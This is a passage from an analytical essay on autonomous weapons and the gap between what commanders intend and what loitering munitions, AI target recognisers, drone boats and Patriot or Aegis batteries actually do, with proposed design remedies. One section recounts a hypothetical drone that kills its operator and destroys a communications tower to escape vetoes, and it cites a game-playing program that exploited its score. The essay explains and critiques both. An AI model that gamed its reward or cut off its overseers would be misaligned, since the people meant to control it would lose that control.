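A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that flies to an area, circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It may travel tens of kilometres and stay up for hours, often without a working radio link to its operator. Patriot batteries, by contrast, stayed where their crews had parked them, and the crews knew which part of the sky they covered.

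On such a flight, the commander expresses intent through a description of the target, an area to search and a time limit. The weapon attacks whatever matches the description within that area and time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the description a "target profile", a generalised approximation of a type of target. The user chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time and place of the strike, as the ICRC points out in a 2021 statement reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on an ICRC website.

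All three instructions are set at launch, and the situation can change afterwards. Suppose a commander sends a munition to a road that only military trucks are using at noon, and by 12.40 refugees are driving down it in similar trucks. If the radio link works, an operator who is watching the video can call off the attack. If jamming cuts the link and the weapon keeps searching, it still follows the noon instructions. It is then no longer under supervised autonomy, because nobody can stop it.

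Such weapons are older than modern AI. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to attack air defence radars. Troops launch it from the ground into a target area, where it can circle for up to nine hours, scanning for radar signals. It dives on any source it finds. How it works is undisputed, and its target description is narrow. As the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, a child in the street won't have "a high-powered radar in their backpack".

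A Harpy can still do something its commander did not intend. A signal can identify a type of radar, but not necessarily who is operating it or what is near it. If a friendly unit with the same type of radar drives into the area in the sixth hour of the flight, its radar matches the target description. The enemy can also switch off its radars, leaving the Harpy with no matching signal. That achieves the commander's aim if it was to keep the radars silent for nine hours, but not if it was to destroy them.

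### Homing on a target and choosing one

People use "autonomous drone" to describe two different capabilities. In homing, an operator picks an object on a video screen and the drone flies itself into that object. In choosing within a class, the operator picks only a kind of object, such as tanks, and software selects the specific target. US policy treats a drone that only homes as semi-autonomous and one that chooses as autonomous.

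Most of the well-documented AI on strike drones in Ukraine is used for homing. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reported in October 2025 that Ukrainian drones lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres alone, so jamming no longer stops them. According to the newsletter Trench Art, small quadcopters began receiving this guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

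Russia has a similar weapon in the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, the operator marks a target, then software follows a high-contrast moving object in the camera picture and corrects the flight path. The software does not classify the object, so the operator alone must judge whether it is a tank or a bus. The drone can depart from the operator's intent if the software starts following a different object, such as a car passing in front of the tank. If jamming has cut the link by then, the operator cannot correct the error.

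CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, reports that homing raises the share of strikes that succeed from 10–20% to 70–80%. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 20% to 80%, in preliminary data from one brigade that used a $70 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A unit needs about seven drones on average for one hit at a 15% success rate, and between one and two at 75%.

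These figures come largely from people who make or use the drones, and Euromaidan Press reported in the war's fourth year that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. The figures also measure only how often a drone completed its attack, so they do not separate failures in which the drone hit a field from those in which it hit a car that was not the target.

Choosing within a class is rarer, and the evidence for it is weaker. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify the target. DroneXL reported in July 2026 that a person still picks every target at the first level of The Fourth Law's autonomy scale. It also said that Ukraine deliberately keeps people choosing the targets of its long-range drones, which spend hours over civilian areas.

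Ukraine has reportedly gone further already. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

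The distinction also weakens as software recognises objects at longer range. CSIS puts the average recognition range in combat at 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, Martyshchenko's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, quotes a speaker who was delighted that the AI finds a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square when "you may not even see" it. An operator who approves that square has formally chosen the target but, like a Patriot officer who approves a shot at a track labelled "missile", knows little about the object beyond the label.

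### How an image recogniser replaces the description

Engineers can write down the signals of an enemy radar, but nobody has managed to write down what a tank looks like from every angle, in every light and half hidden under a tree, so developers train software to recognise tanks from examples. They collect thousands of pictures, mark the tanks in them, and run a program that adjusts millions of numbers until the software's output matches the marks. In use, the software draws a box round an object and gives it a label and a score between 0 and 1. The weapon treats the object as a target if the score passes a threshold.

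The learned numbers and the threshold together make up the target description. An officer could read the invented rule for sea-skimming missiles and work out that a low, fast friendly jet would meet it, but no one can tell from reading the learned numbers whether the software will count a combine harvester as a tank. The only practical way to find out is to show the software pictures of harvesters, which someone must first think to do.

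Unfamiliar conditions cause many of the errors. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. The accuracy of Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, was about 60% and could fall below 30% in snow. Software has improved much since then, so these figures are a poor guide to today's accuracy. The drop still shows that snow can impair a system that has to recognise its target, whereas it has no effect on a rule about speed or height.

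More data improves recognition models, but conditions at the front keep changing. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites researcher Arthur Holland Michel's argument that a battlefield will always be more varied than the data developers use to build and test a system. CSIS reports that Ukrainian recognition models need continual updates with real combat data.

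A learned recogniser can also give a high score to a wrong identification. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile seen at a slant. When testers gave it pictures of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence was about 90%. If a commander let a weapon strike at scores of 0.9, expecting one mistake in ten, about three strikes in four would be mistakes under those conditions. Raising the threshold might not help much, because the score no longer separates missiles from other objects.

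Enemies look for such errors. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a US military test in which eight Marines tried to reach a robot whose software had been trained to detect people. All eight got there undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The software had been trained on people walking, so it did not recognise a Marine under a box as a person.

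Decoys exploit the opposite error. According to CSIS, Ukrainian software detects some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. But software may do better than a tired soldier on decoys like those in its training images and much worse on a new kind. An army that recovers a crashed drone may be able to test its decoys on the captured software, which gives developers a reason to encrypt that software.

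Some popular evidence of fragility is weaker. Kallenborn told The Verge that changing a single pixel can change what an AI concludes about a picture. The best-known single-pixel experiment mostly used images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the attackers could edit the image file directly. An enemy soldier can't shrink a drone camera's images to that size or edit them directly. Kallenborn acknowledged that nobody knew how often such errors happen in real use.

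Drones that use the same recognition software also tend to make the same mistakes, much as two identification checks tend to fail together when both rely on one faulty IFF receiver. If seven such drones view a bus from similar angles and one misidentifies it, the others are likely to do the same, so agreement within the swarm is weak evidence that the identification is correct.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired early because it thought a missile was coming for it. Brookings reports an argument by Larry Lewis, who has researched friendly fire, that an uncrewed system can instead accept more danger and move closer for a better look before anyone uses force. A reconnaissance drone can do this more easily than a munition with ten minutes of battery left.

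### A formation that has scattered

When a target group scatters, it is hard to decide what a weapon may attack, even if the weapon recognises targets perfectly. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a "particular formation of enemy tanks" that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The US directive uses that phrase as one of its examples of a target group that a person may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to seek cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them individually.

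A delay of minutes can greatly reduce the chance that a tank found by a drone is one of those originally chosen. Suppose ten tanks drove off in all directions at 30 kilometres an hour as soon as the reconnaissance aircraft saw them. After 20 minutes they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, a circle of 314 square kilometres. If the region holds one other tank of the same type for every 20 square kilometres, the circle also contains about 16 other tanks, and a tank that a drone happens to find has just under a 40% chance (10/26) of coming from the formation. If the swarm had arrived after five minutes, the circle would cover about 20 square kilometres and contain about one other tank, and the chance would be 91% (10/11).

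If the ten tanks have spread out evenly and the drones search only the inner 20 square kilometres, they will find on average 0.6 tanks from the formation and one other. Limiting the search area therefore reduces the number of wrong tanks the swarm can destroy, but the chance that any particular tank it finds belongs to the formation stays just under 40%.

Which tanks does the order still cover?

| Tank | Does the order cover it? |
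|---|---|
| One that a drone has followed since it left the formation | Yes; it is still one of the tanks the commander chose |
| One that nobody followed, near the place where the formation broke up | Probably, if the swarm arrives within a few minutes; after 20 minutes this is little better than a guess |
| An enemy tank from another unit | No, although the commander may be glad to lose sight of it |
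| A friendly tank of the same type | No, but a recogniser that knows only the type would mark it as a target |
| One from the formation whose crew is surrendering | By its wording, yes, but the law of war forbids attacking the crew |

Misidentifying a friendly tank as an enemy one is a realistic problem. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 and other Soviet designs, and a recogniser trained on the shape of a T-72 cannot distinguish a Russian T-72 from a Ukrainian one.

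One could object that this reading is too strict, because if the order lapses when the formation breaks up, an enemy can defeat the swarm just by scattering. A human tank crew with the same order would chase the stragglers, and few people would call that disobedience. But the crew can consider the order's purpose. If the aim was to stop an attack on a bridge, tanks fleeing the bridge no longer matter much, but a tank from another unit driving towards it does. The crew can also radio for new instructions, while the swarm may have lost its link.

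The order is best read as covering only the tanks that someone can trace back to the formation. If the drones attack other tanks because they look similar, they are choosing targets from a class, and the commander needs to have authorised that separately. An order to strike any enemy tank within 3 kilometres of the bridge for the next 15 minutes might be reasonable, but it requires a different judgement about what else could be there. Just Security argues that the original order leaves it unclear whether or how the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike, and suggests that the Pentagon define the limits of a target group more tightly.

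The problem mostly disappears when targets cannot move. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand, and the drones could then adjust their course and prioritise targets after losing the radio signal. The aircraft were parked, so they were very likely to still be there a few minutes after operators selected them.

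### Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on the 2020 fighting near Tripoli, in which government forces with Turkish support drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. Operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link, which the panel called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

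The panel did not claim that this was the first time a robot had hunted people by itself, though many news outlets took it that way. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the report does not say for certain that a Kargu-2 killed anyone while operating autonomously. The same battle involved heavy artillery and other drones, so it is difficult to attribute any death to one weapon. Kallenborn thought the text "heavily implies" that machine learning selected targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, agreed that the Kargu-2 could work that way but saw no proof that it had.

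The manufacturer, STM, disputes that its drone acted autonomously. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as insisting that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for the final order. Demir was an interested party, and Turkish procedure does not establish how Libyan forces set the drones. The panel was more independent, but its passages on the Kargu-2 include no flight logs or recovered settings. Without them, it may be impossible to tell whether the drones acted autonomously, because a Kargu-2 looks the same when a person is flying it.

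The Libyan case therefore provides no evidence of an intent gap. Even if the drones chose their own targets, the panel describes them hitting the retreating forces that their users wanted to hit.

### Russia's V2U

The physical evidence is better for the Russian V2U, a propeller-driven munition with a warhead of about 3 kilograms. The Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence says the V2U can use AI to search for and select targets. Recovered examples contain an Nvidia computer suited to image recognition, a good camera and a drive that could hold images of the ground for navigation without satellites.

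Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as both advanced and indiscriminate, but recovered hardware is harder to misrepresent than a statement. According to CSIS, V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, while those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment. Such a drone has no radio link for the enemy to jam, but its operators also have no way to stop it.

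The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody controlled these later drones in flight, but they could still have been flying to fixed coordinates rather than choosing targets. The evidence that they chose targets comes from the onboard computer, reports that it runs YOLOv5 (a widely available image recogniser), and how the drones behaved. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems fair.

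The best-known V2U attack took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who works closely with the military, reported that seven V2Us apparently detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle and dived on them. Long War Journal suggests that the recogniser may have been unable to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or that its developers may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because Ukrainian soldiers often drive them.

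Only the first explanation would make the attack an intent gap. Under the second, the weapon did what its users wanted, and the objection is to their intent. A third possibility is that a person was steering, since in May the V2U still had its modem and an operator could fly it by video over the phone network. CSIS says the drone departed from its planned mission in what seems to be the same attack. That would point to a gap, but the published accounts don't include the mission plan. The attack is good evidence that V2Us endanger civilians, but it provides little evidence of why.

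### The US Navy's drone boats, 2025

The US Navy is trying to build a fleet of boats that move in swarms without human command. In July 2025, during a test off California, one of the boats stalled. While officials were working on a software fault, a second boat struck the side of the stalled boat, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained and verified videos of the collision.

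A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain, who went into the water, was rescued and declined medical attention. One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. After the accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers, but did not say publicly whether its software was at fault.

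*The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were*, a post on the blog Isegoria, quotes a later account that appears to concern the towing accident and gives a more specific cause. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent the drone a message that remotely disabled the lock keeping the boat out of its autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. An investigation's finding normally deserves more weight than an anonymous source's claim, but this finding is public only secondhand.

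If the account is right, the accident resembles the loss of the F/A-18 near Karbala, because in both cases someone elsewhere changed the state of a machine and the people beside it did not know. The boat accident was not strictly a mode error, because the operator never meant to send the message. Afterwards the boats received a prominent display of the current mode and a physical button that blocks such commands.

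Boats running Lattice, software from the US company Anduril, also failed in a Navy exercise, and personnel spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes a Wall Street Journal article on the Navy's follow-up report, in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The sailors' warning carries some weight because they wrote soon after the event and had no commercial interest, but the quoted excerpt does not explain what was wrong with the configuration.

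These accounts document only boats stopping or setting off when nobody wanted them to. None describes a boat selecting a target or firing, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an armed version would attack the wrong vessel.

### The simulated drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a thought experiment to a conference in London as if it were a simulation that had been run. In it, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took points away for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. After the story was reported worldwide, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

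The story does show how a badly specified goal can go wrong. Suppose ten sites are worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes three. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, and one that first kills the operator earns 100. A penalty of 50 for killing the operator lowers the second score to 50, so obeying now scores higher, but destroying the tower still earns 100. The score counts every destroyed site, whereas the commander wanted only approved sites destroyed. If only approved sites earned points, the drone would gain nothing by cutting off the operator.

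The story is not evidence about weapons, because no software did any of this. The ending follows from the storyteller's assumptions that the drone could attack its own side, that it had learned where the vetoes came from, and that its designers gave the veto no value. Real software has found loopholes in badly chosen scores, though in less alarming settings. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program's boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same few targets, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

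## Design changes that keep behaviour within intent

The designers of the boat-racing program could have stopped the circling by rewarding the boat for finishing the race. Most fixes for weapons are more mundane, such as a warning on a screen, a separate command for firing, or an alarm that sounds when an identification system fails. Each fix closes a specific gap between what a commander intends and what the weapon does, but nearly all of them add seconds of delay or give a real attacker an opportunity to strike.

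### Showing what a command will do

The order to ready the launchers near Karbala in 2003 led to a launch that the officer who gave it apparently did not intend. A display in the command centre could have closed the gap between the order and the batteries' settings by showing each battery's mode and what the command would do, for example "Automatic. Readying launchers will fire at track 17."

Under the US Department of Defense's directive, an interface must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and give feedback on the system's status. The US Navy's drone boats received a prominent mode display after the towing accident. The case for such displays rests mainly on analysis of past mode errors, which is good evidence that the displays are needed but weaker evidence of how often they would prevent an error.

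A status display can also mislead. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A headquarters display can mislead in the same way if it shows the mode that headquarters last ordered instead of the battery's current mode. It also doesn't guard against an order that an officer gives by voice, unless the warning appears at the battery as well.

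### Asking before firing

A confirmation step requires a person to confirm a command before it triggers a launch. Patriot's Weapon Safe control, which the Army added after the 2003 losses, works this way. Confirmation protects against an order that does more than the officer meant, but it is much less useful against a wrong classification, because the person confirming the launch sees the same wrong label.

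People also get used to prompts. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and used a software update to add more prominent alerts and extra checks. The US road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later, and Kahn and colleagues thought it was unclear whether the changes had worked. Missile crews have more training than drivers and more reason to read a prompt, but they also see the prompt in hundreds of drills where the right answer is yes.

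Designers can slow the habit of approving prompts without checking them by having the system ask for confirmation rarely. If it asks 50 times a shift, the one prompt that would authorise a missile launch looks like the other 49. A prompt that appears only before a launch, and that identifies the track and the evidence for it, at least gives the operator specific information to dispute.

### Limiting automatic fire

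Commanders seldom want automatic fire everywhere and at all times. Limits by target type, sector and time let a crew enter more of the commander's intent into the system. Aegis crews can already write such limits into their stored rules. In its January 2005 summary report, the Defense Science Board asked for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft and for more operator control over Patriot, which would require changes to Patriot's software and displays.

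Suppose a battery allows automatic fire only in a 60-degree sector and only for two hours a day. If friendly flights were spread evenly around the battery and across the day, one in 72 would be exposed to automatic fire (60/360 × 2/24). The actual share would be higher, because commanders choose the sector facing the enemy and the hours of heaviest fighting, which is also where and when strike aircraft return.

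A limit by target type depends on the computer's classification, so restricting Patriot to missiles did not protect the two aircraft in 2003. A sector limit depends only on the target's position, but the measured position can also be wrong. By Iran's account, the launcher that shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 was more than 100 degrees out of alignment, so a 60-degree sector on its display would have covered an entirely different part of the sky.

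Time limits keep settings from staying active long after they are needed. If permission for automatic fire lapses after 30 minutes, forgetting to cancel it does less harm. But the permission may also lapse during a raid, and a crew that has to renew it every half hour may come to do so without thinking.

### Criteria for the local threat

After the loss of Tornado ZG710, the RAF board wanted Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles to be tailored to the Iraqi threat. This changes how the system itself classifies targets, but it increases the risk from a weapon that intelligence has missed.

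Suppose the broad criteria fit 10% of friendly aircraft, while the local criteria fit only 1% but also miss an extra 5% of enemy missiles because they are of an unexpected type. On a quiet day with 998 friendly aircraft and two missiles, the local criteria prevent about 90 false alarms and miss an average of 0.1 more missiles. In a raid with 800 friendly aircraft and 200 missiles, they prevent 72 false alarms and miss ten more missiles. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the local criteria are much better on the quiet day but worse in the raid.

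Local criteria also add a setting that the crew can get wrong. When a battery moves to a different theatre, the crew has to load new criteria, and if they don't, the battery may fail to recognise the missiles it faces.

Evidence from flight tests was slow to arrive. In *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2007), the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E) noted that the Army had scheduled a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target for that December. Ten years later, DOT&E was still asking the Army to conduct such a test to check its models and simulations.

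### Displays that show doubt

A better symbol than the bare "F-14" on USS Vincennes would include the evidence for the classification, such as "missile: speed and dive only, one radar, no IFF reply", so that the person who has to act on the system's judgement could see its basis.

The aircraft identification experiment gives the idea some indirect support. The West Point cadets followed an adviser more readily when they believed it had been tested extensively, so people with military training do seem to use information about reliability. But a confidence score can itself be wrong, as it was in the US Air Force's experimental missile finder. A list of missing evidence is safer, because software can record with certainty whether a reply arrived or a second radar detected the object.

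A more detailed symbol takes longer to read, and a crew under attack may want one word. In automatic mode, the symbol affects the launch only if somebody reads it in time or if designers also make the system hold fire when key evidence is missing. An enemy could exploit the hold-fire rule by jamming the source of the evidence.

### Alarms for IFF and data link faults

An alarm repairs the operator's picture by warning people when a missing IFF reply means little.

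After the loss of the Tornado, the Ministry of Defence published two proposals of this kind from the head of RAF Strike Command, who had reviewed the inquiry. One was to modify the Tornado's IFF so that every type of failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The other was to have every aircraft exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. In May 2004 the ministry wrote that it was implementing the recommendations.

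ZG710 had passed a check on the ground, and a British missile unit that regularly tested the IFF of departing aircraft had logged no fault. A check after take-off would catch a fault that appeared after the ground check, and a cockpit warning would also catch one that appeared later, over Iraq. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF question during its mission, so the crew might have had most of the flight to respond to a warning. They would still have needed to know what to do, and the board judged the existing instructions for flying without IFF to be misleading.

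On USS Gettysburg, by contrast, people did know about earlier IFF failures. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the strike group had essentially not addressed them. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the shift changed as the jets were returning to the carrier, and that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning.

An ordinary alarm could easily have made things worse. Defense-Aerospace cites an account in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. That would produce about 330 alarms a month, and sailors may well get used to silencing them. A mark reading "IFF unreliable" could instead appear beside every unidentified track for as long as the fault lasts, so no one would have to remember an alarm from the previous shift.

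Software could also look for faults that the equipment does not report. Suppose a ship knows the positions of 12 friendly aircraft from its data link and questions them all by IFF. If each normally answers 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that three or more stay silent is about one in 5,000. If a fault on the ship loses half of all replies, that chance rises to about 98%. Three or more silent aircraft would therefore be a good trigger for a warning. But the method needs a working data link, and the Gettysburg's had been failing too.

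### More than $55 million for Aegis

A senior US Navy officer told reporters, including one from TWZ, that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the December 2024 shootdown. For comparison, The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) values another F/A-18F, which the same carrier lost in May 2025, at $60 million. The corrections included the software behind the fleet-wide IFF problem. When the investigation came out in December 2025, another officer said the Navy was still "on a path" to clearing the backlog.

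Public test results do not yet show whether the IFF correction works. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, which covers fiscal year 2025, does not assess it, but it describes a March 2025 test on USS Chosin, a cruiser of the Gettysburg's class. The Chosin and a destroyer tracked targets together over the Cooperative Engagement Capability network, and the exercise revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network. Mechanical and electrical trouble on the ship cut the test short.

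DOT&E also judged one recent version of Aegis not operationally suitable because of low reliability and availability, and reported continuing concerns about the stability of the software in the display system and the main radar. Three months after the shootdown, it was too early to judge the corrections. But the findings matter for every remedy that relies on a screen, because a warning is of little use if the display may fail when the crew needs it.

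### Limits on area and time

A weapon that searches for its own target can still be searching after the situation its commander had in mind has changed, for example because a road has filled with refugees. The US directive therefore requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

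An onboard clock can easily enforce a time limit, but an area limit depends on the accuracy of the weapon's navigation, which an enemy may be jamming. Suppose a munition flies at 30 metres a second without satellite signals, and its position error grows by 2% of the distance it has flown. After ten minutes it has covered 18 kilometres and may be 360 metres from its computed position. A designer can allow for this by shrinking the permitted area as the flight goes on, but eventually there will be no area left for the weapon to search.

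Designers must also decide whether a weapon that reaches its time limit will return, crash in an empty area or destroy itself in the air. Each option needs fuel, a known position or a place where falling debris will not hurt anyone. An enemy who learns the time limit can hide until it expires.

### When the link fails

The cautious response to a lost radio link is to hold fire, but an enemy could then disable the weapon by jamming the link. Ukraine and Russia gave their drones automatic homing to avoid this.

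When the link fails, a weapon's response should depend on how much a person had decided beforehand. If the operator has picked a particular tank and the drone is 300 metres away, continuing the attack stays fairly close to the operator's intention, although the software may still switch to another vehicle. A drone that has not yet chosen a target has no such decision to carry out, so the better default is to break off.

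The choice is harder for a missile battery. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its headquarters. A rule to hold fire without that link would have saved the two airmen, but it would have left the battery defenceless if the anti-radiation missile on its screen had been real. A more modest rule would require more evidence before firing when the link fails, for example from a second look at the flight path.

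### Aborting a shot

An abort control is the last safeguard, for use after all the earlier ones have failed. The mechanism exists, and DOT&E reports that in Patriot tests in October 2012, December 2012 and June 2013, a spare interceptor destroyed itself in flight as planned after another had hit the target. Those tests did not require a person to realise that a shot was a mistake, which is usually the slow part.

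The Washington Times reports that the second missile the Gettysburg fired at friendly jets "deactivated before impact". Neither that report nor the aircrew's account describes a sailor aborting it, so the near miss is not evidence that an abort control saved the aircraft.

The abort control can also create new failures. An enemy who could imitate the abort signal could destroy every interceptor in flight, so the signal needs strong encryption. Lost or outdated codes could then block a genuine abort. A crew may also fire sooner if it believes it can always abort later.

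### Patriot's corrections after 2003

The Army's first large set of software changes after the shootdowns was Post-Deployment Build 6, or PDB-6. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the Army had developed it to address many of the problems behind the friendly fire. The Army also tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, similar in concept to the room from which an Aegis cruiser's crew fights. The Army had come to think that two people in a van were no longer enough, so it wanted a team with better information about the airspace to decide whether to fire.

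The change did not fix the problem at once. Hawley reported that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent" during the test of PDB-6. He also warned that the test crews were underprepared, which made it hard to judge what the new software and command centre had added, since a design can look bad when its operators have not learned to use it.

DOT&E's findings on this and later versions are mixed.

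| Software | Test period | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | 2006–07 | Patriot worked with other air defence systems markedly better than in 2002, but some operators had more work and needed more expertise than Army training required |
| PDB-6.5 | 2009–10 | Performance improved against some threats and worsened against others; the system had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training |
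| PDB-7 | 2012–13 | Performance again improved against some threats and worsened against others |
| PDB-8 | 2016–17 | Overall effectiveness was comparable to PDB-7 or better, but operators had new problems in working with the system |

PDB-8 was meant to address the problems behind the two shootdowns by improving identification, including the current encrypted form of IFF, and reducing false tracks. DOT&E's summary of the PDB-8 test supports a modest overall improvement, but the details are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much the upgrade reduced the risk of Patriot firing on a friendly aircraft. The two earlier versions show that a software correction made for one threat can weaken the system against another.

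In 2006 DOT&E recommended modelling IFF in the simulators used to test Patriot, and in 2010 it still listed this as undone. For at least the first two versions, therefore, the simulators could not reproduce one of the main causes of the Tornado's loss. By 2013 DOT&E no longer listed the recommendation as open.

Some corrections depended on equipment that arrived late or not at all. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army asked for better ways for air defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft. The Defense Science Board expected Patriot's planned successor, MEADS, with three radars per battery and close links to other systems, to provide much of the missing situational awareness by about 2015. The Pentagon decided not to field MEADS and ended its part in developing it in 2013. The Army has since turned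 to a new command system, IBCS. After the 2024 fiscal year, DOT&E was still asking the Army to complete and demonstrate corrections that DOT&E had recommended in a classified March 2023 report.

### The Air Force withdraws Patriot's firing authority

After the 2003 losses, the Air Force let Patriot fire only with its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was the most drastic remedy, and it needed no new software.

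With a confirmation prompt, the same crew looks again at the same screen, whereas a controller elsewhere may know which aircraft are flying home and by what route. Such a controller would have had a better chance of recognising the Tornado or the F/A-18. Recognition would still have been far from certain, because the coalition's air defence systems, according to the Defense Science Board, could not reliably share tracks or match one system's tracks with another's.

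Requiring permission for each launch caused delays. If each permission takes 45 seconds and a battery has two minutes in which it can usefully launch, a controller who handles requests one at a time can approve two shots in time, but the third approval comes 15 seconds too late. In Hawley's view, even one request would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat.

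Hawley calls it lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop. The two shootdowns killed three people, while a single Scud killed 28 at Dhahran. Many missiles hit nothing, but one that struck a crowded camp could have killed more people than the rule was likely to save.

The decision was still easier to defend in April than it would have been on the first day of the war. US troops were days from taking Baghdad and Iraq had fewer chances to launch, while thousands of coalition aircraft were still flying. A rule that requires permission makes more sense as the threat falls, provided someone is ready to lift it if the threat returns.

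A compromise that made an exception for missiles about to hit the battery would still have allowed the shot near Karbala, because the screen there reportedly showed a predicted impact on the battery.

### An invented command: "prepare to fire"

An invented example makes the remedies easier to compare. An officer at headquarters sends a battery the command "prepare to fire", meaning only that the crew should get ready. But the battery is in automatic mode and the command readies its launchers, so the system will immediately fire at any track it classifies as a threat. It has classified one track as a ballistic missile because of interference between radars, but the track belongs to a friendly jet flying home along a published corridor with a transponder that isn't working.

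The screen shows a predicted impact in 40 seconds. An interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach the target, so if the missile were real, the battery would have 25 seconds to launch. The delays in the table are assumed, not measured.

| Remedy | Would it stop the unwanted launch? | Delay if the missile is real |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the command will fire at this track | Yes, if the officer reads it | 2 seconds |
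| Separate consent to fire | Yes, but the crew may then approve the shot by mistake | 5 seconds |
| Automatic fire only when two radars agree | Yes, if the interference affects only one | 5 seconds |
| Automatic fire only towards the enemy's side | No; the jet is coming from there | None |
| Automatic fire that lapses after 30 minutes | Only if the time has run out | None, or 10 seconds to renew it |
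| Criteria fitted to the enemy's missiles | Only if the false track moves unlike any of them | None |
| No-fire corridor | Only if it also covers tracks labelled as missiles | None, but a missile in the corridor gets through |
| Display of doubt and missing data | Not by itself, because the launch does not wait for a reader | None, or 3 seconds if someone must read it first |
| Cockpit warning of the IFF failure | Only if the pilot reports it and the battery learns of it in time | None |
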